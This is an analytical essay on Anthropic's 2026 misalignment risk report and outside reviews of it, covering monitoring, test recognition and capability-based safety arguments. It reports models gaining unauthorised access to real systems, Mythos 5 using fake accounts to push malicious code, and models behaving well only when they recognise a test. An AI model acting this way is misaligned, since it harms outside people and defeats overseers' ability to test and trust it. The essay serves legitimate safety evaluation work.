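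The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts several of the claims but rejects claim 7. Anthropic prepared for the eight pathways because it had thought of them, so its defences against them are weak evidence about how it would handle something it had not anticipated. This objection seems right. Much of the harm in recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do, according to thezvi, and Anthropic's pathways mostly describe deliberate harm.

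### METR's review

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

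A reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it without contradiction. Earlier in the year, METR had already reviewed the February edition of Anthropic's risk report and found one of its arguments inadequate (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

For the October review, METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This weakens claim 5 in particular. The public has a reason to trust the monitoring less but can't examine the examples.

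Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so METR assessed Anthropic's account without collecting new evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR states that its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

### Why a claim based on limited capability expires

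Suppose that one of the pathways takes 40 steps, and the model has to complete every step without anyone noticing. If the steps are independent, the chance of success depends heavily on how reliable the model is:

| Chance of completing each step unnoticed | Chance of completing all 40 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

Developers want their models to make fewer mistakes on long tasks because their customers want this. The same improvement could make a catastrophic plan feasible, even if the model's goals stay the same. A claim of low risk that rests on limited capability therefore becomes weaker with each better model, and nobody knows in advance when it will stop being true.

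Anthropic recognised this in earlier documents. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote that its evidence was strongly reassuring about plans that need long, reliable execution without detection, but less so about harm from a single action. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic treated some errors in its safety work as tolerable at the current level of capability, but acknowledged that more capable models would require greater rigour.

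According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic extended the pilot's conclusion to future models only within a specified scope. A model outside that scope would need a new argument.

One way to renew the August claim is to show that newer models still can't carry out the dangerous plans. This requires tests that the models can still fail, and Anthropic is running short of them. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that, in the report's section on AI systems that automate research, Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk in this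 area too, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer can therefore fail to notice when its old argument needs replacing.

The other way is to base the claim of low risk on something other than limited capability. Anthropic could have a capable model try to get forbidden actions past the monitors, and publish the share of attempts the monitors catch. It could also look for evidence about a model's goals that doesn't depend on the model being bad at hiding them. More clean results from the old tests would add little support, because a more capable model might pass them by hiding its goals.

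In a June progress report, METR (2026) favoured regular assessments of a whole company over a single assessment when it releases a model. An assessment tied to release would never have covered Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. When Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, it again rated the alignment risk as low and referred back to the August report. Fable 5.1 and its sibling Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models Anthropic had released, so a reader would want to know which of the eight claims the company had tested again.

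### Why Anthropic changed "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk "very low". In June, it corrected the summary of Mythos 5's system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks) from "low" to "very low". Two months later, it raised the rating to "low", explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The fourth case happened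 in January 2026, before Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February. thezvi reasonably doubts a defence that depends on Anthropic noticing such incidents.

In a much wider search, Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is good evidence that such incidents were rare, though it relies on Claude to recognise them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

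In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic hadn't reviewed these transcripts when it published the August report, and it listed this as a caveat to claim 2.

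This weakens the claims about detection and shows that a model can do real harm in order to complete an ordinary task. It does not directly contradict the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low, because no catastrophe occurred and the models seem to have been pursuing the tasks they were given.

### Tests that a model recognises

The rule of three works only if a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose that a model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest it fails at its real rate, p. The failure rate in testing is then (1 − r)p, and n clean tests support only the limit

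p ≤ 3/(n(1 − r)).

After 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the model's failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3% if the model recognised 90% of them as tests. If it recognised all of them, the tests give no limit. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the developer also needs to know what share of the tests the model recognises, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

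This problem is growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Researchers also found in 2026 that newer models were becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A good test result can therefore have two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two disagreed about whether the newer models had improved through training or had detected the test. Only improvement through training would be a reason to expect better behaviour in use.

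The four cases in Anthropic's own tests involved the opposite danger. The models attacked real systems after being told that nothing around them was real. A model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real can still do harm if it wrongly believes they are not.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even a model that never recognises a test can look safer than it is if the developer reports only its average result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

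If a model gets five of the six answers right, its single-try score on that question is 83%. But if we draw four of the six at random, the chance that all four are right is 5/15, or 33%. For each family, the researchers multiply the four-answer chances for its four questions to estimate the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, that average would have been only about 61%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. A small random sample of questions could easily miss those families, but a user whose work involves them would see frequent failures.

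These questions test counting, reading and reasoning, and the researchers chose ones that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the figures aren't rates of dangerous behaviour. People also made mistakes, with 90.8% of their individual answers to the original questions correct. The difference between the two measures still matters for a safety claim, since an agent may face the same decision hundreds of times a day.

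Unreliability has the opposite effect on claim 4, because a model that sometimes gets easy questions wrong may also make a mistake during a long covert plan. If developers make models more consistent, ordinary users will benefit, but Anthropic will lose part of its reason for thinking that the models can't carry out such a plan.

### Recording assumptions and doubts

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. A good one also lists its assumptions and the known reasons for doubt, so that readers can tell which conclusions to reconsider when something changes. For example, if a new model turns out to be good at covert reasoning, a reader of Anthropic's report can see that claim 1 is in doubt and that much of the rest of the argument depends on it.

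Anthropic lists three doubts besides test recognition. Its models might have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the argument. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that models might have learned to do well on the alignment tests in particular.

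Stating a doubt has little value if it doesn't affect the conclusion. thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection and then proceeds as before. Anthropic's doubts did affect the overall rating, though. The eight claims taken at face value would imply a very low risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it was uncertain about them.

Some assumptions need to be checked regularly as well as listed. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters failed to run on a large set of conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. This failure concerns a different section of the August report, but the misalignment argument also relies on safeguards. An automated test that regularly sent a message the filters should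 block might have revealed the problem within a day.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes a more basic criticism in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that AI companies' safety claims are still too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate, and readers could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job.

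Cotra's criticism also suggests the best argument for making such claims without proof. Anthropic was already using these models, so it had to judge their risk whether or not it published anything. Because it divided that judgement into claims and gave reasons for them, METR could accept the conclusion on different grounds, and thezvi could reject a specific claim. Nobody could have done either with a bare assurance that the models were safe. Thezvi was initially sceptical of these reports but now welcomes them because Anthropic has revealed alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose.

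The argument is weaker when the evidence stays secret. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to rely on METR's judgement.
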